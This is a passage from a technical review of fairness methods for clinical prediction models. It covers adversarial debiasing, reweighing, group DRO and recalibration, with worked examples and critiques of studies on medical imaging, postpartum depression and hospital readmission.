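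Kurian and colleagues tested a fairness penalty on 3,300 retinal scans for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions. They measured unfairness as one minus the average of two ratios: the lowest group's true-positive rate divided by the highest group's, and the same ratio for false-positive rates. Averaged over age, race and sex, unfairness fell from 0.354 under standard training to 0.226 with the penalty on the retinal scans, and from 0.254 to 0.127 on the X-rays. AUROC fell by only 0.006 from 0.845 on the retinal scans, and by 0.007 from 0.749 on the X-rays.

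The method had the lowest average unfairness of the six fairness methods compared, though its lead over the others is less certain than its improvement on standard training. On the retinal scans, a mutual information penalty, which is related to the prejudice remover, had an unfairness of 0.252, and the standard errors of the two methods' results (0.033 and 0.044) are larger than the difference between them. But the mutual information penalty lowered AUROC by 0.061, clearly more than the new method did. Using only one of the new method's two terms gave an unfairness of about 0.25, so both terms seem to contribute.

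These results are better than those of Pfohl and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, who found that equalized odds penalties closed gaps only by lowering AUROC substantially. But Kurian and colleagues did not measure net benefit or calibration, which their method seems most likely to harm. They chose the threshold that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which gives a missed diagnosis and a false alarm equal weight only if half the patients are ill. They also tested each model on images from the same source as its training data, and the X-ray set included only patients with at least one of the three conditions. They suggest that the penalty should help intersectional subgroups, because a badly scored patient often belongs to several groups, but they report results for only one attribute at a time.

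## Adversarial debiasing and hidden demographic information

Adversarial debiasing compares groups using a second model, called the adversary, whereas a penalty such as MMD uses a formula that the developer fixes before training. The adversary learns to predict each patient's group from what the clinical model has computed about them. If it does better than chance, the clinical model still holds information about the group, and the next training steps alter the clinical model to remove that information.

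### Encoder, predictor and adversary

The usual design has three parts. The encoder turns a patient's record into an encoding, which is a list of numbers. The outcome predictor turns the encoding into a risk score. The adversary turns the same encoding into a probability for each group, for example 70% that the patient is a woman. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed this design in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) to help a model trained on one source of data work on another. Their adversary predicted which source an example came from. For fairness, developers train the adversary to predict the protected attribute instead.

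Let L be the outcome predictor's loss and M the adversary's loss, which is low when the adversary identifies groups well. Both sides work on the same quantity,

L − λM.

The encoder and predictor minimise it, while the adversary maximises it by making M small. The solution to this minimax problem is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own weights.

In each training step, the program runs a batch of patients through all three parts and computes both losses. It adjusts the predictor's weights to lower L and the adversary's weights to lower M. It changes each encoder weight w by the rule

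w ← w − μ(∂L/∂w − λ ∂M/∂w),

where μ is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as w increases. Suppose that increasing w lowers L at a rate of 0.3 and M at a rate of 0.5, because w strengthens a signal that helps to predict both the disease and the patient's sex. The bracket then equals −0.3 + 0.5λ. With λ at 0.4 this is −0.1, so w rises and the encoding keeps more of the signal. With λ at 1 it is 0.2, so w falls and both predictions get worse. A strong adversarial term can therefore remove clinically useful information if it also reveals the group.

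Standard training software minimises a single loss, so it needs an extra component to push M up. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer for this purpose. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the encoding forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by −λ, which lets standard software carry out the rule above. After training, the developer discards the adversary, and a clinic can use the model without knowing a patient's group.

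### The adversary's input sets the fairness criterion

The criterion that training promotes depends on what information the adversary receives:

| Information the adversary receives | Criterion |
|---|---|
| The encoding or the score | Demographic parity |
| The encoding or the score, plus the true outcome | Equalized odds |
| The encoding or the score, only for patients who had the event | Equal opportunity |

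Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, also proved that how well the best possible adversary can identify groups limits how unfair decisions can be. They rate an adversary by the share of group A that it identifies correctly, plus the share of group B, minus 1, so random guessing gives 0 and perfect identification gives 1. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, the clinic flags 20% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 0.3. An adversary could predict group B for every flagged patient and group A for the rest. It would be right for 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so its rating would be 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, the same as the gap. The best possible adversary does at least as well, so its rating is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any decision that depends only on the encoding, including decisions by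 models that other developers later build on it.

An adversary that also receives the outcome can make this comparison separately among patients with and without the event. Its best rating sets an upper limit on the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. In the example, that sum is 0.51. An adversary that does not receive the outcome has the same weakness as demographic parity, because a model that drives its rating to zero cannot predict perfectly when event rates differ between groups.

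Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the model's output instead of an encoding. This is a weaker requirement, because an encoding can hold group information that never reaches the score, but the guarantee then covers only that score. They tested the equalized odds version on census data, where the model predicted who had a high income. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap between women and men in the share of high earners the model missed shrank from 8 percentage points to 1, almost entirely because the model missed more men. The miss rate rose from 37% to 43% for high-earning men and stayed at about 45% for high-earning women.

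### Unstable training and false reassurance

Adversarial training is harder to control than a penalty because each model's best weights depend on the other's. In a toy problem, one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it, so the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size μ at the same time, each step multiplies their squared distance from the solution by 1 + μ², so they spiral outwards and never converge.

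Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proved that their method meets the chosen fairness criterion if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough. However, they acknowledge that the first step of the proof requires conditions that neural networks seldom meet. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first attempts often came closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and gradually increasing the adversary's influence during training helped.

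Even when training is stable, an adversary that does no better than chance may mean that the encoding holds no information about the group, or only that this adversary failed to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how to distinguish the two cases. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative while an adversary predicted the author's race, for which dialect served as a proxy. Half the tweets came from each group, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same encodings. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on new tweets.

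A likely reason is that the adversary was trained on the output of an encoder that kept changing, while the fresh classifier was trained on a fixed one. Adversarial training did remove some information, since a fresh classifier reached 64.5% accuracy on encodings from ordinary training, compared with 56% on the adversarially trained ones. But on balanced groups, 56% accuracy corresponds to a rating of 0.12 in the terms of Madras and colleagues, which means that decisions based on the encoding could still differ by 12 percentage points between the groups. One would have inferred no gap from the adversary's own accuracy. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Raising λ also had a limit, because above 5 the network could no longer do its main task.

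### Tests on patient records

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) used vital signs and routine blood tests to screen emergency patients for COVID-19. They trained a network on 114,957 pre-pandemic patient visits to Oxford's hospitals and 701 visits by patients with confirmed infections. To promote equalized odds, they gave the adversary both the network's score and the true diagnosis, from which it predicted the patient's ethnicity. They also added the ratio L/M to the objective to guide the early training steps, a term that shrinks as the predictor improves and the adversary gets worse.

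They tested the model on 72,223 patients in Oxford and three other English hospital groups. They had set the threshold for a true-positive rate of 0.90, but the rate in the tests was only 0.84 to 0.87, with or without the adversary. They measured unfairness as the standard deviation of each error rate across ethnic groups, which would be zero under equalized odds:

| Hospital group | Spread of true-positive rates, standard → adversarial | Spread of false-positive rates, standard → adversarial |
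|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.039 → 0.022 | 0.057 → 0.054 |
| Portsmouth | 0.049 → 0.048 | 0.036 → 0.036 |
| Birmingham | 0.099 → 0.098 | 0.051 → 0.039 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.096 → 0.095 | 0.104 → 0.097 |

AUROC fell only slightly, by at most 0.010, but the spread of true-positive rates improved clearly only in Oxford, where the training data came from. Elsewhere it changed by 0.001, too little to be meaningful. The Bedfordshire test included 36 Black patients, about four of whom would have had COVID-19 if their rate matched the average there. Detecting one more of these cases would have raised the group's true-positive rate by about 25 percentage points.

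Yang, Soltan and colleagues also pooled patients from all four hospital groups and trained an adversary to predict each patient's hospital instead of their ethnicity. The spread of true-positive rates across hospitals fell from 0.020 to 0.017 and that of false-positive rates from 0.053 to 0.048, while AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.902. They conclude that the method "demonstrably improved" fairness. Both spreads did narrow, but most of the improvements are slight.

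Small groups caused more trouble in Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*. They used a well-known data set on 768 women of Pima heritage, of whom 81 were over 50. They compared logistic regression with a small neural network that had a gradient reversal layer and an adversary for age group. On their main test split, the network found a much larger share of the older women with diabetes:

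| Age | Women with diabetes | Found by logistic regression | Found by adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) |
| 30–50 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 19 (66%) |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 7 (78%) |

The rise of 22 percentage points for women over 50 comes from two patients in a test group of 13. At the same time, the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups grew from 0.10 to 0.22, because the oldest group went from worst-served to best-served and the youngest group's result fell by one patient.

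When Yata and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random splits, the mean gap fell only slightly, from 0.328 to 0.303, with standard deviations of about 0.28 and 0.27. The gap shrank in three splits, grew in one and stayed the same in one. The repeats also weakened the claim that the model neglected older women, because average recall (the true-positive rate) under logistic regression was 74% for women over 50 and 45% for those under 30. With adversarial training, recall for the youngest group was almost unchanged at 44%.

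The adversary probably did not cause the gain on the main split. It received the encoding without the diagnosis, so it encouraged equal flagging rates across ages, but the difference in flagging rates between the oldest and youngest groups grew from 35 to 44 percentage points. The comparison also cannot isolate the adversary's effect, because logistic regression differs from the network in other ways too. Yata and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they chose λ using the test patients. Their study is most useful for showing how easily a single split can produce an impressive fairness result.

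### Sex, age and race in medical images

Deleting the race field from a patient's record doesn't remove information about race from their chest X-ray. Neural networks can predict a patient's recorded race, sex and age from medical images far better than radiologists can. A diagnostic model could use this information as a shortcut, relying on a correlation in the training data that has no clinical basis. For example, if older patients in the data more often have an enlarged heart, the model might raise its score for that condition whenever a patient looks older in the image.

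Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for such shortcuts in 3,456 models they trained on chest X-rays from Boston. They froze each encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the patient's attributes from the encoding, much as Elazar and Goldberg did with tweets. The better an encoding predicted an attribute, the more the model's error rates tended to differ between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, and 0.59 for sex when the task was to detect a collapsed lung. This does not prove that the models used the demographic information, because an encoding can contain information that never affects the score.

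In the Boston data, the false-negative rates for enlarged hearts of models with standard training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial training, which removes demographic information, closed this gap with a similar AUROC, as did group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst-served group. However, for recognising X-rays with no finding, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration error between groups, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues would suggest.

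Debiasing can also shift a disparity from one kind of error to another. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, trained a network to detect pneumonia and tested it on 1,000 X-rays, 250 with and 250 without pneumonia for each sex. They then retrained it with an adversary for sex and batches balanced by sex and disease status. To keep training stable, they raised λ from 0 to 0.45 over the first ten passes of fine-tuning.

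| | Men, before → after | Women, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detected, of 250 | 205 → 215 | 200 → 201 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 55 → 63 | 73 → 69 |
| AUROC | 0.882 → 0.878 | 0.837 → 0.851 |

The gap in false alarms shrank from 18 patients to 6, mostly because false alarms increased among men. The gap in true-positive rates grew from 0.020 to 0.056 because nearly all the extra detections were in men. Both of those gaps could be due to chance, as their confidence intervals include zero.

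The result fits the design, though, because the adversary received image features without the diagnosis and so promoted equal flagging rates, not equal detection. The difference between the sexes in the total number of patients flagged fell from 13 to 8. An adversary that also received the diagnosis would have targeted the gap in detection directly. Haupt and colleagues warn against calling the retrained model fairer in general, because fewer false alarms could spare women unnecessary antibiotics, but the missed cases may matter more in screening.

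They also tested the two changes separately. The AUROC gap between the sexes was 0.045 with neither change, 0.027 with balanced batches alone, 0.003 with the adversary alone and 0.026 with both. The adversary alone appears to narrow the gap most, but it is unclear why adding balanced batches should widen it again. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.045, so the order could easily change with another test set.

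For *MEDFAIR*, a much broader comparison, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models on ten sets of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They compared standard training with ten alternatives, three of them adversarial, and ranked the methods on each combination of data set and attribute. None of the alternatives was significantly better than standard training on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the AUROC gap between groups.

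The choice of which trained model to keep mattered more. Developers usually train several versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues instead considered only versions in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and kept the one with the highest AUROC for its worst-served group. With standard training, this significantly improved performance for that group without a significant loss in overall AUROC. A hospital or developer can do this without any fairness algorithm if the validation data include enough patients from each group.

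The MEDFAIR result is compatible with the success of adversarial training in Boston because the two studies measured different things. Zong and colleagues relied mainly on within-group AUROC, which stays the same when all of a group's scores shift together, whereas Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, which such a shift can change. MEDFAIR could also have missed a modest benefit. With eleven methods and about 20 combinations of data set and attribute, the standard formula requires a difference of more than three places in average rank for significance, and several of the data sets had only a few hundred scans.

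### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

A hospital that buys a model needs it to be fair to its own patients, who may differ from those in the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their Boston models on five other chest X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over consistently. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three more. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for collapsed lung with sex and race combined, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

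In one of their examples, a model trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate (a difference of 0.1 percentage points). On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. The Stanford results could not have revealed this problem, because it arose from switching to the Boston X-rays, which affected the two sexes differently.

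Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared rules that a developer can use to choose a model without testing at the new site, across 42 combinations of outside data set, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose encoding held the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, the adversarial approach of Ganin and colleagues had the smallest average gap at the new sites. This is the best evidence for adversarial debiasing in medical imaging, but the published p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ exaggerates its strength. A rank test on 42 results per method cannot give so small a value, so the researchers probably calculated it from the 1,000 resamples they drew from those results.

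Other evidence on transfer is less favourable. Zong and colleagues tested models on X-rays from a second hospital and on brain scans from a different type of scanner. Again no method significantly beat standard training, and some ranked above it on the original data but below it on the new data. In the COVID-19 study, nearly all the improvement in true-positive rates also occurred in Oxford.

The problem now extends to foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that other developers adapt to their own tasks, so one model's faults can spread to many products. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined one such model's encodings of 127,118 chest X-rays and found differences by sex or race in ten of 12 comparisons. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*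 (2025) tested another model on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, using 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients over 80 and those aged 18–40 by more than 20 points for 45 findings. The largest gaps are unreliable because some findings appeared in little more than 100 images across all ages, but chance alone is unlikely to explain large age gaps in almost every finding.

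## Reweighting patients and training for the worst-served group

Reweighting keeps the ordinary prediction loss and changes only how much each patient counts in it. The computer minimises

(1/N) Σ wᵢL(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where wᵢ is the weight of patient i. Setting every weight to 1 gives standard training. Most common methods accept weights, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, so a developer needs neither an adversary nor a new loss. The developer can fix the weights in advance, or let them change during training so that the group the model currently serves worst counts more.

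### Breaking the link between group and outcome

The best-known fixed weights come from reweighing, a method that Kamiran and Calders introduced in 2012. A patient in group a with outcome y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a)P(y)/P(a, y).

The numerator is the share of patients who would have that combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share who actually have it. Suppose that a data set has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are in group B, and that 100 patients had the event, of whom 10 are in group B. If group and outcome were unrelated, group B would have 20 events, so each of its 10 counts double:

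| Patients | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, event | 90 | 80 | 0.89 |
| Group A, no event | 710 | 720 | 1.01 |
| Group B, event | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Group B, no event | 190 | 180 | 0.95 |

The weights change the event rate from 11.25% in group A and 5% in group B to 10% in both, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. They do not give group B more influence overall, because its 200 patients still have a total weight of 200.

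Reweighing can also spoil calibration. Take a patient with a true risk r, and let w₁ and w₀ be the weights of patients in the same group with and without the event. The weighted loss is lowest at the score s for which

s/(1 − s) = (w₁/w₀) × r/(1 − r).

The ratio w₁/w₀ is 2.11 in group B and 0.88 in group A. If the model can tell the groups apart, a patient with a true risk of 10% would therefore score 19% in group B and 8.9% in group A. At a treatment threshold of 15%, a clinic would treat only the patient in group B. The higher scores in group B would be about right only if the records had missed half of that group's events.

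Resampling shifts the scores in nearly the same way as weighting. The developer draws patients at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so the 10 patients in group B who had the event appear about 20 times. The copies add no new information, and a flexible model may memorise them.

### Balanced data and separate models

Developers also "balance" data in ways that affect calibration differently. One way is to give every group the same total weight. In the example, each patient in group B gets a weight of 2.5 and each patient in group A gets 0.625. Within each group w₁/w₀ is then 1, so accurate scores still give the lowest loss. The weights matter mainly when the model is too simple, or the data too few, to fit both groups well.

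Balancing the outcomes distorts predicted risks much more. If the 100 patients with the event get the same total weight as the 900 without it, everyone's predicted odds rise ninefold, and a patient with a 10% risk gets a prediction of 50%. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict death in hospital, warns against treating balancing groups and balancing group–outcome combinations as interchangeable.

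Fitting a separate model to each group avoids any compromise between them. Each model matches the event rate in its own group, which helps calibration when the group is large. But group B's model would have only 10 events to learn from, and its scores could easily be further from the true risks than a shared model's.

### Postpartum depression and the problem of missing diagnoses

Park and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, tested reweighing on models of postpartum depression. They started from the US Medicaid records of 573,634 women, 55% of them White and 38% Black. After adjustment for risk factors, White women had about twice the odds of a recorded diagnosis. The results for logistic regression were:

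| | Flagging rate of Black women ÷ that of White women | True-positive rate of Black women − that of White women |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Race removed from the inputs | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Reweighing | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover penalty also reduced bias more than removing race did. Reweighing worked about as well in a second model, which predicted the use of mental health services. The review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* reports that reweighing raised that model's ratio of flagging rates from 0.45 to 0.85 and shrank the gap in true-positive rates from −0.11 to −0.02.

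Whether the reweighed scores are better depends on why White women had more diagnoses. In *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues point to survey data suggesting that doctors were slower to screen Black women and detect their symptoms. If so, the recorded outcome has label bias, a model calibrated to it underestimates Black women's risk, and reweighing moves the scores in the right direction. But the correction is crude, because Black women with undiagnosed depression stay in the training data as healthy patients, and the extra weight goes to those with a diagnosis, who may have different symptoms or better access to care. The true-positive rates also leave out women with undiagnosed depression.

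*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion for a postpartum depression model intended for use in a US health system. The study compared two ways of removing race, two versions of reweighing and a combination. Some of the weights used a published depression rate of one in seven instead of the 9.8% recorded in the hospital's 2019 data, because the records probably reflected who had received treatment. Removing race gave the best overall balance of performance and fairness. It also suited the health system's reviewers, who doubted that doctors would know how to interpret race as a predictor. The hospital's model was only somewhat unfair initially, so reweighing had less to correct than in the Medicaid data.

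Changing the label addresses missing diagnoses more directly. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) defined depression as a score above the clinical cutoff on a screening questionnaire. In 19,430 patients, its models did not show the usual bias against racial and ethnic minorities, who had higher rates of positive screens and lower false-negative rates. But the AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.64, while the model that Liu and colleagues started from had reached 0.94 in an earlier study. Differences in patients and inputs could explain some of the gap. Another reason may be that a history of psychiatric care is better at predicting who will get a diagnosis than who will become depressed.

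Sasseville and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in primary care and rated reweighing and relabelling among the most promising approaches. Their rating of reweighing relies heavily on the study by Park and colleagues, so the later result from Liu and colleagues considerably weakens the support for that rating.

### Higher accuracy, more missed cases

*Predictive Models for Low Birth Weight* (2025) shows how a fairness method can appear to help a group while missing more of its cases. It used 191,943 births in Arkansas to predict which babies would weigh less than 2,500 grams, so that health plans could offer extra support during pregnancy. The event rate was 14.3% for Black births and 7.3% for White births. The comparison covered six approaches:

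- a separate model for each racial or ethnic group;
- a model without race or ethnicity;
- resampling, so that each group supplied the same number of births;
- separate decision thresholds for each group, applied to the original model, the model without race and the resampled model.

For Black births, all six raised accuracy, the share of predictions that were correct. Five of the six significantly lowered the true-positive rate, and resampling to equal group sizes was the exception. The extreme case was the original model with separate thresholds, where accuracy rose from 0.508 to 0.735 and the true-positive rate fell from 0.824 to 0.565. With the published event rate, these figures imply the following for every 1,000 Black births:

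| | Original model | With separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-weight births found, of 143 | 118 | 81 |
| False alarms | 467 | 203 |

The health plan would avoid about seven false alarms for each additional baby it missed. The next step after a flag was something like a visit from a community health worker. The trade-off might be good if that step were a risky treatment, but the researchers recommended keeping the original model, even though they considered it unfair. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never flagged anyone would be right for 86% of Black births.

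None of the approaches significantly changed the AUROC in any group. They mostly shifted the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The fall in the true-positive rate with separate models may come from the researchers balancing the training set so that low-weight births were as common as others. If they did this for each separate model, the higher rate of low birth weight among Black births would no longer have raised their scores.

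### Hospital readmission in 2026

In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (2026), Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An weighted patients by race alone, using w(a) = P_target(a)/P_obs(a), so patients from a group with 5% of the records and 10% of the target population would count double. They capped the largest weights and left race out of the model's inputs. They predicted readmission within 30 days using data on 101,766 hospital stays by people with diabetes. They then repeated the analysis on synthetic claims data from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, generated by a program to resemble real claims.

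| | Diabetes data, standard → weighted | Synthetic claims, standard → weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.206 → 0.124 | 0.693 → 0.730 |
| Equalized odds ratio | 0.444 → 0.291 | 0.656 → 0.625 |
| AUROC | 0.648 → 0.640 | 0.798 → 0.796 |
| Brier score | 0.231 → 0.213 | 0.187 → 0.183 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest groups' flagging rates. The equalized odds ratio, as the study defines it, is the lowest group's true-positive rate divided by the highest, so 1 is ideal. In the diabetes data, the parity difference improved and the odds ratio got worse, although the confidence intervals before and after overlap for both. In the claims data, neither improved. The weighted model also had extra inputs recording which data were missing, so the study cannot show the effect of the weights alone.

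A larger problem is that both models had poor Brier scores (the average squared difference between score and outcome). In the diabetes test data, 11.2% of stays led to readmission, so giving every patient a score of 11.2% would produce a Brier score of 0.099. The models' Brier scores were more than twice that. Both models were trained with balanced outcomes, which inflates everyone's scores. The weighted model had a lower Brier score despite ranking patients slightly worse, which suggests that its scores were lower overall. Fewer patients would then have reached the fixed threshold of 50%. If the flagging rates of two groups fell from 40% and 20% to 20% and 10%, the gap would halve, but one group would still be twice as likely to be flagged. Something similar could explain why the flagging gap narrowed here while the ratio of true-positive rates worsened.

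Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An disclose that an earlier version of their manuscript reported gains in both discrimination and fairness, and that these gains disappeared when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data. They also report calibration slopes between 1.48 and 3.90 (1 is ideal) across racial groups, and conclude that the model is not ready for clinical use.

### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

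With fixed weights, the developer has to decide beforehand who should count more. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, makes that decision during training. Let ℓₖ be the average loss in group k and qₖ the group's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Each training step has three parts:

1. The program draws a batch of patients and computes ℓₖ for every group.
2. It multiplies each qₖ by exp(ηℓₖ), where η controls how fast the weights move, and rescales them to add up to 1.
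3. It adjusts the model slightly to lower the weighted sum Σ qₖℓₖ.

Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.4. With η at 1, the second group's weight rises to 0.55 after one step. If the losses did not change, that weight would reach 0.88 after ten steps. In practice, the extra weight should lower the second group's loss, and if another group becomes the worst-served, weight starts to shift to that group.

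The aim is to minimise the largest group loss, max ℓₖ, which differs from making the losses equal. Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, a second has 0.70 in both, and a third has 0.85 in A and 0.72 in B. Equal performance would require the second model, which is worse than the first for A and no better for B. Selecting for the best worst-case performance would give the third, which is better than the first for both groups even though its gap is wider. Worst-case training therefore avoids making one group worse off without helping the other, but it can still sacrifice a lot of performance in one group for a tiny gain in the other. For example, it would select a model with 0.73 in both groups over one with 0.90 in A and 0.72 in B.

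A group's loss depends partly on how common the event is, so the group with the highest loss is not necessarily the worst served. In Stanford's hospital data, 4.1% of patients aged 75–90 died during their stay, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30–45. A baseline model that gave everyone the average risk for their age group would have a loss of 0.17 among the older patients and 0.04 among the younger ones, although it could not distinguish between patients within either group. Group DRO would put nearly all the weight on the older patients. One remedy is to subtract each group's baseline loss from its ℓₖ before updating the weights, and another is to update the weights using each group's AUROC instead of its loss.

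### The broadest test on hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested most of these ideas together. They predicted the same three outcomes as the 2020 study of fairness penalties (death in hospital, a long stay and readmission), using an updated version of its Stanford data with 212,140 patients. They also predicted deaths among intensive care patients, 21,139 in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, another US database. For groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, they compared standard training with training a separate model for each group, balancing batches by group, five versions of group DRO, and choosing the trained model that did best for its worst-served group.

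With few exceptions, no approach beat standard training for every group, or even for the worst-served one. None improved the readmission model, and standard training was also best on the intensive care data. The exceptions were mostly small gains in calibration. In the Stanford model of hospital deaths, for example, balanced batches cut the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.3. Separate models roughly halved the error for patients aged 18–30.

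Group DRO by age reduced the calibration error for patients aged 75–90 but made predictions worse for younger patients, as expected if the oldest group's higher death rate had shifted the weight towards that group. The version that subtracted the baseline loss did the least harm, and the version guided by AUROC did the most. Choosing a model by its worst group's AUROC raised the overall AUROC by 0.007 but did not improve it for the worst-served group, and it increased the overall calibration error. This kind of selection helped in Zong and colleagues' medical imaging comparison, so its value seems to depend on the data.

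The general result likely arises because a flexible network with plenty of records can fit each group without much compromise, so changing the groups' weights does not change which scores are best. The available data cannot remove the error that remains. Pfohl and colleagues infer that improving predictions for a group may require more patients from that group, or new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict, but their experiments did not test either remedy.

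The study also had limited power to detect improvements. The Stanford test set would have contained about 41 Black patients who died, and the 95% confidence interval for Black patients' AUROC was 0.77 to 0.87. Pfohl and colleagues note that reweighting might help more with simpler models, smaller data sets or more extreme imbalance between groups. They also examined only one attribute at a time. Even so, a hospital with a large data set has little reason to expect group DRO to be worth the extra tuning, since the simpler alternatives usually did better.

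### Searching for a range of trade-offs

William La Cava introduced fairness-oriented multiobjective optimisation (FOMO) in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (2023). Unlike group DRO, which produces one model for one definition of the worst case, FOMO produces a set of models with different trade-offs between fairness and other objectives. The developer can compare these trade-offs before choosing a model. A hospital might, for example, ask for high accuracy together with a low false-negative rate in the worst-served group.

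FOMO searches for patient weights by trial and error. It starts with, say, 100 sets of weights, trains a model with each, and measures every model on all the chosen objectives. It discards any set whose model does worse than another on one objective and no better on the rest, then mixes and slightly alters the remaining sets to create new ones, and repeats the process. The final models approximate the Pareto frontier, the models for which no known alternative improves one objective without worsening another. Because the search uses only the final measurements, the objectives can include error rates at a threshold, which ordinary training cannot optimise directly.

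Searching for a separate weight for every patient becomes impractical in large data sets. FOMO can instead use a small "meta-model" that calculates each patient's weight from protected attributes such as age, race and sex. In a test on census data, this reduced the number of values to search for from 1,010 to 8. It did not significantly improve the trade-offs, so its main benefit is speed.

La Cava took the difference between each subgroup's false-negative rate and the overall rate, multiplied it by the share of all people who were in the subgroup and had the event, and used the largest result as the measure of unfairness. This weighting makes the measure more stable on new data, but it can hide serious problems in small groups. If 10% of each group has the event, a gap of 2 percentage points in a group containing half the patients counts as 0.001, while a gap of 40 points in a group containing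 1% of patients counts as only 0.0004. A developer worried about small groups would need a different objective, which FOMO allows.

In tests on four data sets about crime, income, law school and school pupils, FOMO found significantly better trade-offs than GerryFair, an earlier method that also handles overlapping subgroups. The data sets had at most about 2,000 records each, and some models that offered the best trade-offs in training no longer did so on new data. None of the four data sets was medical, but researchers have since tried FOMO on emergency admissions.

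## Recalibrating risk scores within subgroups

Recalibration adjusts the scores of a finished model, whereas penalties, adversaries and weights act during training. It aims to make predicted risks match observed rates within each group, not to equalize error rates across groups.

### Adjusting the intercept and the slope

Suppose that a model gives the patients in one group a score of 10%, but 15% of them have the event. Adding 5 percentage points to every score in the group would be crude, because a patient at 1% would jump to 6% and a patient at 97% would end up above 100%. Developers therefore work with log odds, logit(s) = log[s/(1 − s)], and add a constant c for the group:

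logit(new score) = c + logit(old score).

This is recalibration by intercept, and it multiplies the odds of everyone in the group by the same amount. In the example, the odds have to rise from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.15/0.85 = 0.176, so the multiplier is 1.59 and c is 0.46. A patient with a score of 5% has odds of 0.053, which become 0.084, a risk of 7.7%. That patient has just crossed the 7.5% threshold that US doctors used for statins before the 2026 guideline. (If the scores in the group vary, the multiplier changes a little. With half the patients at 5% and half at 15%, it would be about 1.61.)

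An intercept can't help when a model is too extreme, as models that fit their training data too closely tend to be. Suppose that patients with a score of 5% have a true risk of 10%, while patients with a score of 40% have a true risk of 30%. No single multiplier raises the low scores and lowers the high ones. The usual answer is to add a slope b:

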